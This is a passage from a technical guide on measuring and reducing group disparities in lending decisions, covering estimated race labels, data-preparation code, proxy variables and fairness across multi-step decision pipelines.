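Linking means matching applicants to another dataset that already records their group, such as North Carolina's voter file, which lists names alongside self-reported race. This avoids a new survey, but it misses people who aren't registered to vote, can match the wrong person, and uses information people gave for another purpose. The Federal Reserve also described Regulation B's general prohibition as covering "noting" an applicant's characteristics as well as inquiring about them, so a US lender needs legal advice before it attaches race from a voter file to a loan record.

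A test panel is a group of volunteers who state their group membership and agree to let the organisation run their details through its system. The labels are reliable and consent is clear, but volunteers may differ from ordinary applicants, and panels are usually small. With 500 people from each group and selection rates near 50%, chance can move the measured gap between two groups by about 6 percentage points either way. This makes the measurement too imprecise for a release limit, but a panel is still useful for checking the accuracy of estimated labels.

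### Estimating group from name and address

A lender that has no labels usually estimates them with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods to calculate the probability that a person belongs to each racial or ethnic group. The CFPB used BISG in the investigation that led to a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans, and Meta has used estimated race to adjust who sees housing adverts.

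Suppose an applicant's surname is equally common in groups A and B, so it gives even odds. The applicant lives in a neighbourhood we'll call Northside, home to 0.02% of all B people and 0.005% of all A people. The formula, which Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, set out in general form, gives

probability of B = (0.5 × 0.0002) ÷ (0.5 × 0.0002 + 0.5 × 0.00005) = 0.8.

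A person from group B is four times as likely as a person from group A to live in Northside, so living there changes even odds to four to one in favour of group B. The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group. That assumption is wrong when, for instance, relatives who share a surname live near each other.

### Why the same estimates give different disparities

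The lender still has to turn probabilities into selection rates. It can assign everyone above a cut-off, such as 0.5, to group B. Or it can weight each applicant by probability, so that someone with a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a person in group B and 0.2 in group A.

Suppose 1,000 applicants live in Northside, each with a 0.8 probability of being in group B, and 1,000 live in Southside, where the probability is 0.2. The lender approves 400 people in Northside and 700 in Southside. With the cut-off, all of Northside counts as B and all of Southside as A, so the selection rates are 40% and 70% and the gap is 30 points. With weighting, B's rate is (0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 700) ÷ 1,000, or 46%, and A's is 64%, so the gap is 18 points.

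A third method, regression, fits one approval rate per group to the totals in both neighbourhoods. Rates of 80% for A and 30% for B fit exactly, which gives a gap of 50 points. Which method is right depends on how approvals divide between A and B within each neighbourhood, which the lender can't see.

| How approvals really work | True gap | Cut-off | Weighting | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
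| Only neighbourhood matters | 18 | 30 | 18 | 50 |
| Neighbourhood matters, and A has a 10-point advantage within each | 24 | 30 | 18 | 50 |
| Only group matters | 50 | 30 | 18 | 50 |

All three rows produce the same 400 and 700 approvals, so even perfectly accurate probabilities can't show which row is true. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) proved in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that this problem is general. Without strong assumptions, estimated labels can only narrow the disparity to a range. In the example, the range runs from a 10-point advantage for B to a 70-point advantage for A. The first extreme would require the lender to refuse every A applicant in Northside and approve every B applicant in Southside, so an analyst can reasonably narrow the range, provided they write down their assumptions.

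Kallus and colleagues calculated ranges of possible disparity for 14,903 US mortgage applications. The ranges were wide and included zero. The records had no surnames, so the researchers estimated race from county and income. Surnames and smaller areas should give narrower ranges.

### What studies with known race have found

Researchers can measure the error directly where people have reported their own race. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) estimated race in about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, using the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract. The cut-off overstated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them, as in the middle row of the table. The cut-off overstated the gaps because it selected Black and Hispanic applicants in tracts where their own group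 predominated, and these applicants had lower approval rates than those living elsewhere. Weighting understated the gaps because most people lived in tracts where white applicants were approved more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. Raising the cut-off increased the overstatement, and a cut-off of 0.9 left 63% of applicants unclassified.

The direction of these errors can differ between datasets. In *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) studied 54,248 mortgage applications from the Los Angeles area. Black applicants' approval rate was 86.9% of white applicants', and both the cut-off and weighting underestimated this gap. This was partly because census figures describe residents rather than applicants. Hispanic people made up 45% of the area's population but only 17% of the applicants.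 Regression with population figures adjusted for applicants' incomes had a typical error of 2.2 percentage points in the ratio, compared with 10.6 for weighting with the standard figures.

That is a large improvement, but the test favoured regression. The mortgage records had no surnames, so Fisher and colleagues at the company Stratyfy drew them at random according to each applicant's race. Surnames therefore had no connection with approval once race was accounted for, as regression assumes. In a separate simulation, they let living in one area directly change the chance of approval. When the effect was about 30 points, regression did worse than the simpler methods.

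Xin and colleagues found that using estimated race overstated one price gap and understated another in the same dataset. They matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters to average car-insurance prices for their postcode, age and sex. Based on self-reported race, Black voters faced prices $2.66 a month higher than white voters. When race was estimated from first name, surname and address, that gap grew to $3.42, while the gap between Asian and white voters shrank from $2.04 to $1.77. Assigning each person to the most likely group had labelled about a third of Black voters as white. Mixing the groups in this way would by itself have reduced the Black–white gap to $1.71, but the labelling errors and the prices both varied by neighbourhood.

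A lender that must rely on estimates should therefore calculate the disparity by more than one method and report the range of results. If FAIR-01 passes under weighting but fails under the cut-off, the lender doesn't yet know whether it has met the requirement. A self-test survey or a panel could show which assumption is more accurate for its applicants.

### Measuring without seeing individual labels

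Applicants may be more willing to state their group if no engineer can look up the answer. One technique, secret sharing, splits each label between two organisations. Suppose the label is 1 for a person in group B and 0 for anyone else. The applicant's browser splits a 1 into two random-looking numbers, such as 73,204 and 26,797, which add up to 1 after dropping multiples of 100,000. The lender receives one number and an outside auditor the other, and neither can work out the label from its number alone. To count the successful applicants in group B, each organisation adds up its numbers for everyone who received an offer. The organisations then combine only their two totals, again dropping multiples of 100,000, to get the count, which is 840 in this example.

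Totals can still reveal a person's group label. If the lender runs a test on 200 applicants and repeats it without one of them, the difference between the results shows that person's label. The system should refuse tests on small groups and add a little random noise to each count, which is called differential privacy. An error of 10 in the count of 840 changes the selection rate by half a percentage point, but the same error in a subgroup of 50 people changes it by 20 points. These methods make it safer to ask people for their group labels, but they don't remove the legal limits on asking, and encrypting an estimated label doesn't make it more accurate.

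### Storing the labels

Group labels should be in a separate dataset from the model's inputs, so that nobody trains a model on them by accident. Vasudevan and Kenthapadi's *LiFT* describes LinkedIn's fairness toolkit, which works with this arrangement. An engineer gives the toolkit the locations of the model's results and the protected characteristics, along with the identifier that links them. The toolkit takes only the columns it needs from each dataset, joins them, calculates the measures and writes a report. This works only if every step of data preparation keeps the identifier. The joined table is also sensitive, and the toolkit caches it in memory and on disk for speed, so access controls have to cover the temporary copy as well as the original.

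For the invented lender, the testing program would have permission to read the labels, and engineers would see only its results. A few named people could open individual records, and the system would log each time they did. Each label needs a record of where it came from, such as this invented one:

```yaml
applicant_key: 48213
probabilities: {A: 0.20, B: 0.80}
source: name-and-address estimate
census_tables: surnames 2010, neighbourhoods 2020
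obtained: 2026-11-03
permitted_use: fairness tests only
delete_after: 2028-11-03
```

The record keeps the probabilities because storing only "B" would force every later test to use the cut-off method. The lender needs the source when it compares releases, because a change of source can change the measured gap even if every decision stays the same. In the middle row of the table, replacing cut-off labels with self-reported ones would reduce the gap from 30 points to 24. The deletion date has to allow for legal retention periods, since a US lender that can't produce the required records of a self-test can lose the self-test privilege.

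## Refactoring the data-preparation code

Before a model can learn from a lender's records, code has to load them, join them to other tables, remove unusable rows and fill gaps. Over the years, this code often grows into long scripts that many people have edited. Suppose group B makes up 20% of the records at the start but only 16% of the data that reaches the model. In a long script, it is hard to tell whether the cause is a filter, a join that drops people with no match in the other table, or an old default value that makes a later filter reject people.

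Refactoring, or restructuring code without changing what it is meant to do, is the first of the three practices that Huang and colleagues propose. It is meant to show how each data-preparation step affects each group. Refactoring can't make decisions fairer by itself, because the new code should produce the same decisions as the old. It helps only if people then find and fix problems they would otherwise have missed, and no study seems to have measured whether they do. Researchers have measured how individual preparation steps affect fairness, and some of the effects are large.

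### One step before and after

In this invented example, the lender trains its credit model on 10,000 past loans, 8,000 to people in group A and 2,000 to people in group B. The original script includes these lines:

```python
df = pd.read_csv("loans_final_v3.csv")
df = df.dropna(subset=["income"])
df = df[df["months_since_loan"] >= 12]
```

The second line removes every loan with no recorded income. An engineer turns it into a named step with a version number, and runs it through a function that counts the groups before and after:

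```python
def group_counts(rows, labels):
    return labels.loc[rows["applicant_key"], ["A", "B"]].sum()

def run_step(step, rows, labels, log):
    before = group_counts(rows, labels)
    result = step(rows)
    after = group_counts(result, labels)
    log.append((step.__name__, before, after))
    return result

def drop_missing_income(rows):   # version 1.2
    return rows.dropna(subset=["income"])

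loans = run_step(drop_missing_income, loans, labels, log)
```

The counting function uses the applicant key to look up each person's group probabilities in the separate label table and adds them up without copying them into the loan data. The engineer still has to remove the key before training, because account numbers can reveal, for example, the branch where someone applied.

The new code removes the same loans as the old code, and the engineer can confirm this by running both on the same data and comparing the results row by row. If the lender later decides to treat missing incomes differently, the engineer should make that change in a separate edit. Otherwise, when a result changes, nobody will know whether the new policy or a mistake in the refactoring caused it.

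Once every step runs this way, the log looks like this:

| After this step | Group A | Group B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load past loans | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Drop loans with no income | 7,560 | 1,440 | 16% |
| Drop loans under a year old | 7,350 | 1,400 | 16% |

The income step removed 28% of group B and 5.5% of group A. The next step removed another 250 loans without changing group B's share.

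A small group can lose many of its members with little change in its share of the data. If a group makes up 1% of the data and a step removes half its members, its share falls by only about half a percentage point. The log should therefore record the fraction of each group that remains after each step, as well as each group's share.

The same step can also distort the fairness test. FAIR-01 uses the latest 10,000 "complete" applications. If an engineer takes "complete" to mean "with no blank fields", the test will leave out many people in group B. The lender still has to decide on their applications, so the test data should include them.

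### Making old results reproducible

The formulas for the fairness measures should be in one shared module, which reads its limits from the requirement file. If each script has its own copy of the formulas, one script may compare each group with group A while another compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate. An old limit can also remain in a forgotten notebook after the head of lending changes the official one.

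Many steps use random numbers, for instance to split the data into training and test sets. Unless the seed (the number that starts a random sequence) is fixed, two runs of the same code can give different fairness results. A single fixed seed makes a result repeatable, but that result may be unusually good or bad. Using several fixed seeds and reporting the spread of results is safer.

Fixed seeds don't prevent every error. Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024) built their study, *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, on CleanML, a benchmark that already used fixed seeds. They found a bug that sometimes shuffled the results at random, so that a score for one cleaning method appeared under the name of another. After fixing it, they ran the whole study twice on identical machines to check that the results matched.

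To reproduce an old result, the lender needs the data, code and settings that produced it. An invented record might look like this:

```yaml
test: FAIR-01, version 3
run_on: 2026-11-20
data: loans snapshot 2026-11-03
labels: labels snapshot 2026-11-03
code: commit 41ab7e
seeds: [11, 12, 13, 14, 15]
```

Nobody can rerun the test after the group labels reach their deletion date. The lender should keep the group counts from the log beyond that date, provided no count is small enough to identify someone.

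*flowengineR*, the R package for building workflows, enforces much of this arrangement. An engineer lists the data, input variables, protected characteristics, seed and method for each step in a single "control object", and edits an entry there to replace one method with another. Each step accepts only the inputs it declares.

The package's demonstration uses synthetic bank data and reports running times, but it does not report whether decisions became fairer. Adjusting the training data for fairness roughly doubled the time needed for a gradient-boosted model (a common type built from many small decision trees), from about 4 seconds per 1,000 rows to 8 or 9. Adjusting predictions after training added almost no time. The example is unsuitable for lenders to copy unchanged because its training formula includes gender and age alongside income and credit score, and FAIR-01 bans sex as an input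 to the credit model.

### Tracking groups through existing code

A lender with hundreds of scripts can't rewrite them all at once. *Lightweight Inspection of Data Preprocessing in Native Machine Learning Pipelines* (Grafberger, Stoyanovich and Schelter, 2021) introduced mlinspect, a Python library that can count groups without any changes to the script. It runs the script once and intercepts calls to pandas and scikit-learn, two widely used data libraries. From these calls it builds a map of the operations, counts the protected groups after each one, and warns the user if a group's share changes by more than a set limit. If the script deletes the column that records group membership, mlinspect keeps each value attached to its row and continues counting.

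*mlinspect* (Grafberger, Guha and colleagues, 2021), which describes a demonstration of the tool, includes a small example with data on two people aged 60 and two aged 20. A filter that keeps only one postcode removes one of the 20-year-olds and changes the age split from 50/50 to roughly 67/33. In a larger example about hospital patients, a filter on county changes the racial mix because county and race are correlated. That script also fills in missing values for race with the most common one, which would record people of unknown race as members of the majority.

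In tests with up to a million rows, the running time that mlinspect added grew in proportion to the number of rows. The prototype couldn't yet handle custom functions, loops or branches, so it worked best on code that already consisted of standard operations in a clear order. Refactoring code into that form therefore makes a tool like this more useful. The two 2021 papers show that mlinspect can find problems in example scripts, but neither includes a test of whether models become fairer when engineers use it.

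mlinspect also examines one operation at a time and can miss a problem that spans several, as Grafberger (2024), in *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans*, points out. A later tool from the same research, mlwhatif, makes altered copies of a pipeline, for instance with a different way of filling gaps, and runs them to see how accuracy and fairness change. This matters because a change in a group's share doesn't show whether anyone's decision changed. Epple (2024), in *Fairness-Monitoring in Data Preparation Pipelines*, a bachelor's thesis, works backwards from the model. If the model fails a fairness measure, Epple's system uses changes in the data's size, balance and missing values to suggest which step was responsible.

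### How much a single step can matter

*Fair Preprocessing* (Biswas and Rajan, 2021) provides the most direct evidence, from a study of 69 preparation steps in 37 pipelines built on five public datasets. Most of the pipelines came from Kaggle, a data-science competition website. For each step, Biswas and Rajan built a copy of the pipeline without it, or with a neutral alternative if they couldn't remove it. They trained both versions on the same data and compared their predictions for the same people. They then checked whether the changed predictions favoured one group, and repeated each experiment ten times.

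One pipeline predicted whether people in a German dataset were good credit risks. Men's rate of "good" predictions was 11.7 percentage points higher than women's without the pipeline's two preparation steps, and the gap fell to half a point with them. One of those steps, which kept only the most predictive inputs, changed the prediction from good to bad for 3.6% of men and 1.1% of women. An engineer who deleted that step because it seemed biased against men could have made the outcome much less equal.

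Of the data-preparation steps, resampling, which adds or removes training rows to balance the outcomes, had the largest effects and increased bias in three of the four datasets tested. Keeping only a few inputs also often increased bias. Converting categories to numbers was risky when it imposed an arbitrary order. For example, one pipeline numbered 667 surnames, which treated surname 600 as greater than surname 20. Rescaling numerical inputs was usually harmless, although the same rescaling method favoured opposite groups in two pipelines with different types of model.

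The study also examined a pipeline that predicted reoffending and filtered out proportionally more men than women. Earlier researchers had flagged this as a possible problem, but Biswas and Rajan found that the filter's effect on every fairness measure was below 0.005. So the fall in group B's share from 20% to 16% is a reason to investigate the income step, but it doesn't show that the step makes the credit model less fair. To find out, the lender has to train the model both ways and compare the results.

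Biswas and Rajan suggest that engineers could also cancel one step's bias by choosing a later step with the opposite bias, and they show this working on the German data. This seems fragile for a production system. It is a version of the correction cascade, and since the effect of rescaling can reverse with a different model, the two biases might start to add up after an upgrade. The figures also need some caution because the German dataset has only 1,000 people, another has 891 passengers of the *Titanic*, and results for both varied more between runs than those for the larger datasets.

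### Missing values and automated cleaning

The lender could keep the 1,000 loans with no recorded income by filling in a value, a technique called imputation. Biswas and Rajan found that *Titanic* pipelines that dropped incomplete rows were more biased than those that filled the gaps. But they compared only a few pipelines, which also differed in other ways, and larger studies suggest a different conclusion.

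Guha and colleagues trained 26,400 models on five datasets about income, credit and heart disease. For each data-cleaning method, they compared 100 models trained on cleaned data with 100 trained on uncleaned data. For missing values, they compared filling them in with dropping incomplete rows from the training data. The table shows the share of comparisons in which the gap between groups clearly grew or shrank.

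| Cleaning | Gap measured | Grew | No clear change | Shrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill missing values | True positive rate | 37% | 48% | 15% |
| Fill missing values | Positive predictive value | 22% | 47% | 31% |
| Replace extreme values | True positive rate | 49% | 48% | 4% |
| Replace extreme values | Positive predictive value | 24% | 61% | 15% |
| Reverse suspected wrong outcomes | True positive rate | 5% | 14% | 81% |
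| Reverse suspected wrong outcomes | Positive predictive value | 48% | 19% | 33% |

Replacing extreme values is the hardest of the three kinds of cleaning to justify, since it also reduced accuracy in nearly half the comparisons. The effect of the other two on fairness depends on the measure. Filling in missing values more often widened than narrowed the difference in true positive rates, but more often narrowed than widened the difference in positive predictive values. Reversing outcomes suspected to be wrong did the opposite, though each of those results comes from only 21 comparisons. The results also depended on which groups were compared. When Guha and colleagues compared combinations of two characteristics, such as white men and Black women, filling in missing values narrowed the difference in positive predictive values in 52% of comparisons and widened it in only 6%.

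Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2025), in *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques*, also found that dropping incomplete rows gave the fairest results on average. They deleted values from three standard datasets and compared dropping rows with three simple ways of filling the gaps. It made little difference whether values were missing at random or more often for disadvantaged people. But the best method often depended on the type of model.

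Dropping rows may look fair partly because it produces a weaker model. When error rates are equal across groups, a model that is worse at telling repayers from non-repayers has a smaller gap in selection rates, as the earlier formula shows. Bhatti and colleagues describe an earlier study by Fernando and others in which filling in missing values produced less equal selection rates but higher accuracy than dropping rows.

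Dropping rows is also only possible in training. An applicant with no recorded income still needs an answer, so the lender must have a way to handle the missing value when the model is in use. A model trained only on people with recorded incomes has never learned from applicants like this.

These studies don't support any single default, so the lender should include several treatments of missing income among the 20 candidate models that FAIR-01 requires, and choose between them using FAIR-01's measure. A suitable treatment often exists. Guha and colleagues examined 40 combinations of dataset, characteristic, error type and measure. In 37 of them, at least one cleaning method did not make fairness worse, and in 17 at least one improved both fairness and accuracy.

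One candidate could mark a missing income as "not stated" and let the model learn what that mark predicts. For categorical inputs, such as occupation, Guha and colleagues found that a special value like this improved fairness slightly more often than filling in the most common category. But 56% of the lender's 1,000 loans with no income went to people in group B, compared with 16% of the other loans, so the "not stated" mark would itself be a proxy variable for group membership.

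### Testing for proxy variables

To find out how much the inputs reveal about group membership, the lender can train a separate model to predict each person's group from them, then test it on people it hasn't seen. Plain accuracy is misleading here, since guessing A for everyone is right 80% of the time. A better test takes one random person from each group and asks how often the model gives the person from B the higher probability of belonging to B. Pure guessing would succeed half the time. These results are invented, apart from the first, which follows from the loan counts above:

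| Inputs used to predict the group | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Whether income is missing | 61% |
| Postcode | 74% |
| All inputs | 82% |
| All inputs except postcode | 79% |

Postcode is a strong proxy, but deleting it reduces the overall figure by only 3 points because other inputs carry much of the same information. Deleting an input can also increase bias. Biswas and Rajan's results on selecting inputs suggest that a model with fewer inputs may rely more heavily on a remaining biased input.

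The group labels for this test should be self-reported. If the lender estimated them from names and addresses, postcode will predict them well simply because they were derived partly from addresses.

A high figure shows that the inputs contain information about group membership, but not that the credit model uses it. The next step is to retrain the credit model without the suspected proxy and compare impact ratios and default rates. If removing postcode narrows the gap and barely affects defaults, the lender has little reason to keep it. Income is also a proxy, but FAIR-01 lists it as justified. The lender should record why it keeps each strong proxy. Under the current Regulation B, the legality of a neutral input can depend on the lender's intent.

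In *FairLint-DL*, Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026) trained a small neural network on 1994 US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. Race had almost no direct influence on the predictions, with an importance score of 0.010 compared with 0.891 for education. Yet selection rates still differed widely between racial groups, with a ratio of 0.56. They conclude that race probably affected the predictions through proxies, which are other inputs correlated with it.

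FairLint-DL is an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. When a developer right-clicks on a data file, the tool trains its own neural network on the data, then varies characteristics such as race and sex while keeping everything else about a person the same. The analysis takes about 12 seconds, plus 77 seconds of training the first time. The tool is named after linters, which are programs that check source code for mistakes, but it doesn't examine the developer's code.

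The tool's main result on the census data was that 96% of the 500 people sampled faced discrimination. On the German credit data, the figure was 100%. These numbers are hard to accept because the formula averages a person's predicted probability over all the variations and then measures how uncertain that average is. Someone with a 50% chance under every combination of race and sex would get the maximum score, even though changing race or sex made no difference. The tool counts anyone who scores above 0.1 bits as facing discrimination, which covers every average probability from about 1.3% to 98.7%. This would explain why the German figure was 100% even though the lowest chance across the variations was on average 94% of the highest.

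FairLint-DL's group comparisons don't have this problem, but they describe the tool's own network, which uses the protected characteristics as inputs. The lender's credit model may not use them. The tool can give an early warning about a dataset, but the lender still has to test its own model.

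## Designing the components of a decision flow

The invented lender may still reject a far larger share of group B than of group A, even if careful data preparation gives it a credit model that treats both groups acceptably. Applicants must pass an identity check and an eligibility rule before they reach the model, and these steps can also affect the two groups differently. Suppose the three steps have the invented pass rates below, each calculated only from the applicants who reach that step.

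| Step | Group A applicants | Pass rate | Group B applicants | Pass rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | 8,000 | 95% | 2,000 | 88% | 0.93 |
| Eligibility rule | 7,600 | 90% | 1,760 | 82% | 0.91 |
| Credit model | 6,840 | 60% | 1,443 | 54% | 0.90 |
| All three steps | 8,000 | 51.3% | 2,000 | 39.0% | 0.76 |

Each step has a ratio of at least 0.90, so three teams that each test their own step against FAIR-01's release limit of 0.80 will all pass. But the ratios multiply, so the three steps together have a ratio of 0.76, below the limit.

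To guarantee an overall ratio of 0.80, the lender could require a ratio of about 0.93 at each of three steps, or 0.95 at each of four. This rule would be too strict, since it would reject a flow in which one step had a ratio of 0.85 and the others treated the groups equally, even though the flow would meet the overall limit. FAIR-01 avoids this by applying its limit to loan offers. The ratios for individual steps then help show where a gap comes from.

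The credit model could also offset the gap caused by the earlier steps, but only by favouring group B. To match group A's 51.3%, it would have to approve 71% of the B applicants who reach it, compared with 60% of the A applicants. This would probably require separate approval thresholds for the two groups, which is legally risky. It is usually better to fix the steps that cause the gap.

### When fair steps make a fair flow

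Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, worked out conditions under which fairness carries over from one step to the next. They studied hiring in two stages, an interview decision and then a job decision, and compared groups only among qualified people, as equal opportunity does. A qualified candidate's chance of getting the job is a product of two chances:

P(job | qualified) = P(interview | qualified) × P(job | interview, qualified).

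If both factors are equal across groups, their product is too. Advantages multiply across stages. If a minority group's chances are 1 + ε times the majority's at the interview stage and 1 + δ times at the job stage, its overall chances are (1 + ε)(1 + δ) times the majority's.

In one example, 90 majority applicants and 10 minority applicants, all equally qualified, compete for 20 interviews and 2 jobs. If the employer makes minority applicants three times as likely as majority applicants to get an interview, they can together expect 5 interviews and 0.5 jobs. If it instead makes them three times as likely to be hired once interviewed, they can expect only 2 interviews but the same 0.5 jobs. If it makes them three times as likely to get an interview but a third as likely to be hired once interviewed, the two disparities cancel out, and they can expect 0.2 jobs, which matches their 10% share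 of applicants.

The multiplication is valid only if nobody gets the job without an interview and each stage is fair to people who are qualified for the job. Bower and colleagues admit that the second condition is demanding when choosing whom to interview. Whoever sorts the applications may look for a good résumé, and some people who could do the job well have never had advice on writing one.

The lender's eligibility rule could cause the same problem. Suppose it requires two years at the same address and passes everyone who meets that condition. Among people who would repay, 80% in group A meet it, but only 60% in group B. If the credit model then approves 80% of the repayers who reach it in either group, the flow approves 64% of A's repayers and 48% of B's, even though both teams can truthfully report equal treatment at their own step.

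### When fair parts make an unfair whole

Bower and colleagues' result covers a series of filters that serve one decision. When different decisions compete for the same person, the whole can be unfair even if every part is fair by the right standard. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved this for individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances. Their main example is an employer and a seller of household goods competing for the only advert slot on a web page.

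Suppose Ann and Ben are equally suited to a job, so the employer bids to show each of them its advert with probability 0.5. A seller of household goods bids for Ann with probability 0.8 and for Ben with 0.2, because Ann is much more likely to buy. If the seller wins whenever both bid, Ann sees the job advert with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and Ben with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Each advertiser is fair by the standard of its own task, but Ben is four times as likely as Ann to see the job advert.

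Changing the tie-breaking rule would not solve the problem in general. According to the theorem, for any tie-breaking rule and any two tasks on which people differ, some pair of classifiers is unfair when combined even though each is fair on its own. The theorem doesn't establish how common such pairs are. Dwork and Ilvento think the problem occurs often in practice and cite a study by Lambrecht and Tucker in which adverts meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because other advertisers were competing for some groups' attention.

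One remedy is to pick an advertiser at random first and let only that advertiser decide whether to bid. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, Ann and Ben would each see the job advert with probability 0.25. However, more advertising space would go unused, since Ann would see no advert 35% of the time instead of 10%.

Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components one at a time can't reliably show whether a system is fair, because fair components can combine into an unfair system and seemingly unfair ones can combine into a fair system. Group fairness measures can also mislead. An employer that checks its hiring by race and sex may overlook unfairness to parents of a particular race and sex, especially if another system, such as advertising, has already treated parents differently.

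In a plain series of steps for one decision, the damage to individual fairness is limited, because the difference between two applicants' chances of passing every step can't exceed the sum of the differences at each step. If two similar applicants have a 90% and an 80% chance of passing each of three steps, their chances of passing all three are 73% and 51%. The difference grows from 10 percentage points to 22, and the limit is 30.

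That limit disappears when a later step compares people with one another, as Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) showed in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*. In their main example, a company picks a team and later promotes its best performer. If the company always puts minority employees in a team with a stronger majority colleague, they will rarely win promotion, whether the aim was to give them a mentor or to hold them back. Separate audits of team selection and promotion would miss this, because everyone had a fair chance of joining a team and the best performer was promoted each time.

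A lender could make the same mistake in manual review. Suppose staff may approve half the files in each batch, and the software groups files by branch. A borderline applicant from a branch with many strong files will be rejected, but might have been approved in another batch. Shuffling files from all branches would give similar applicants similar competition, but reviewers could no longer use their knowledge of their own area.

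Testing the whole pipeline at once would catch unfairness of this kind. But Dwork and colleagues point out that such a test gives little guidance on how to design any one step, and that nobody can change one step without reconsidering the rest. An end-to-end test can also make a disparity look smaller. Suppose two similar candidates each have a 10% chance of getting a job, after which one has a 90% chance of promotion and the other 10%. Measured from the start, their chances of promotion are 9% and 1%, a difference of only 8 points. A lender that charges different interest rates should therefore compare the rates among successful applicants as well as outcomes for all applicants.

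Their alternative is to agree in advance on a family of rules that later steps may use, and to design the early step to work fairly with all of them. The mathematics covers two stages and assumes a reliable measure of how similar any two people are, which lenders don't have. Teams can still use the underlying idea by writing down what their step requires from the others and what it guarantees in return.

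### Rules for building each component

End-to-end tests need records that connect every step, so each component should log its inputs, output, version and reason. An invented entry for the eligibility rule might be:

```yaml
applicant_key: 48213
component: eligibility rule
version: 7
settings: rules-2026-10-14
inputs: {months_at_address: 19}
output: reject
reason: months_at_address below 24
```

The log holds another copy of applicants' personal data, so it needs access controls and a deletion date, as the group labels do. The reason for a decision is easy to record when a rule produced it, but harder when a machine-learned model did, because any short explanation of the model's output is an approximation.

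The 24-month limit should be in a settings file rather than in the program. Huang and colleagues warned about hand-set approval thresholds that nobody revisits, and a threshold is much easier to find in a settings file. It is also easier to change, and if the release tests run only when someone edits code, a manager could alter the limit without triggering them. The lender therefore has to give settings version numbers and test them like code.

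Each component should also have a written description of the population it was designed for. The credit model was trained on data from people who had spent at least two years at one address. If the lender lowers its minimum to one year, the model will start to score people unlike any in its training data, although nobody has changed the model. The description could specify at least 24 months at the same address and 14% to 21% of applicants from group B (the current share is 17%). A program can compare each week's applicants with that description. Somebody has to keep it up to date, and a strict check will flag harmless changes, such as those caused by a successful advertising campaign in a new city.

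The final decision should be recorded in one place. Otherwise the credit model's database may show an approval that a reviewer later reversed in another system, and two analysts will calculate different selection rates from the same applications. The record should include the amount and interest rate, because an offer that an applicant can't afford is worth little. Dwork and Ilvento make the same point about university admission without enough financial aid. However, every team then depends on that record, so an outage affects them all.

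The lender should also set a limit for each group's rejection rate at each step, and alert a named person when a rate exceeds its limit. The eligibility rule normally rejects 18% of group B, so the limit might be 25%. With 100 group B applicants a week, chance alone would set off this alert once or twice a year, and each false alarm would take time to check. A person should receive the alert because software that automatically loosened the rule might hide the real cause, such as a faulty feed of address data.

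Manual overrides need the same records and measurements as automated steps. Suppose staff review applicants who fell just short of the credit model's threshold, 500 from group A and 120 from group B. They approve 100 (20%) from group A and 12 (10%) from group B. The impact ratio for this step is 0.50, but the ratio for the whole flow falls only from 0.76 to 0.75, because the step gives a few people a second chance instead of filtering everyone. The difference still deserves attention, since chance would produce one that large only about 1% of the time. Reviewers have to enter a reason for each decision, which slows them down, and many will choose "other" if the form offers it. The lender should also measure who gets a review.

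### Finding the steps behind a gap

The three automated steps leave a gap of 12.3 points between the groups. One way to divide this gap among the steps is to calculate how it would change if group B passed one step at group A's rate and nothing else changed.

| Step equalised | Group B approved | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | 42.1% | 3.1 points |
| Eligibility rule | 42.8% | 3.8 points |
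| Credit model | 43.3% | 4.3 points |

These add up to 11.2 points, not 12.3, because the steps interact. An extra applicant who passes a fairer identity check also benefits from a fairer credit model. If the lender wants shares that add up to 100%, it can take the logarithm of each step's impact ratio. This method assigns 28% of the disparity to the identity check, 34% to the eligibility rule and 38% to the credit model.

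This arithmetic assumes that extra applicants would do as well at later steps as the applicants who already get there. To find out whether they would, an engineer can replay logged cases through the flow with one component replaced:

```python
def replay(cases, steps):
    return {c.key: all(step(c) for step in steps.values())
            for c in cases}

before = replay(cases, steps)
after = replay(cases, {**steps, "eligibility": rule_v8})
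```

The first replay runs the decision flow unchanged and should reproduce the logged decisions exactly. If it doesn't, the log is missing something, and the result of the second replay means little.

Suppose version 8 of the eligibility rule would pass 91% of group A instead of 90%, and 88% of group B instead of 82%. The arithmetic gives an impact ratio of 0.81 for the three steps, just above FAIR-01's limit. But in the replay, the credit model approves only 40% of the 76 extra applicants from group A and 20% of the 106 from group B, perhaps because people who moved recently have shorter credit records. The ratio rises only to 0.77, so the new rule alone doesn't meet the limit.

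Replay needs data that the original flow may not have collected. If the lender buys credit reports only for people who pass the eligibility rule, it can't score the people the rule rejected and may have to buy reports for a sample of them. Replay also can't account for people who would have applied if they had known about the new rule.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Meta has replayed logged cases on a much larger scale to test a correction to its advertising system. That system is also a decision flow, which Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) divides into the audience an advertiser chooses, the data prediction models use, and the resulting ad delivery.

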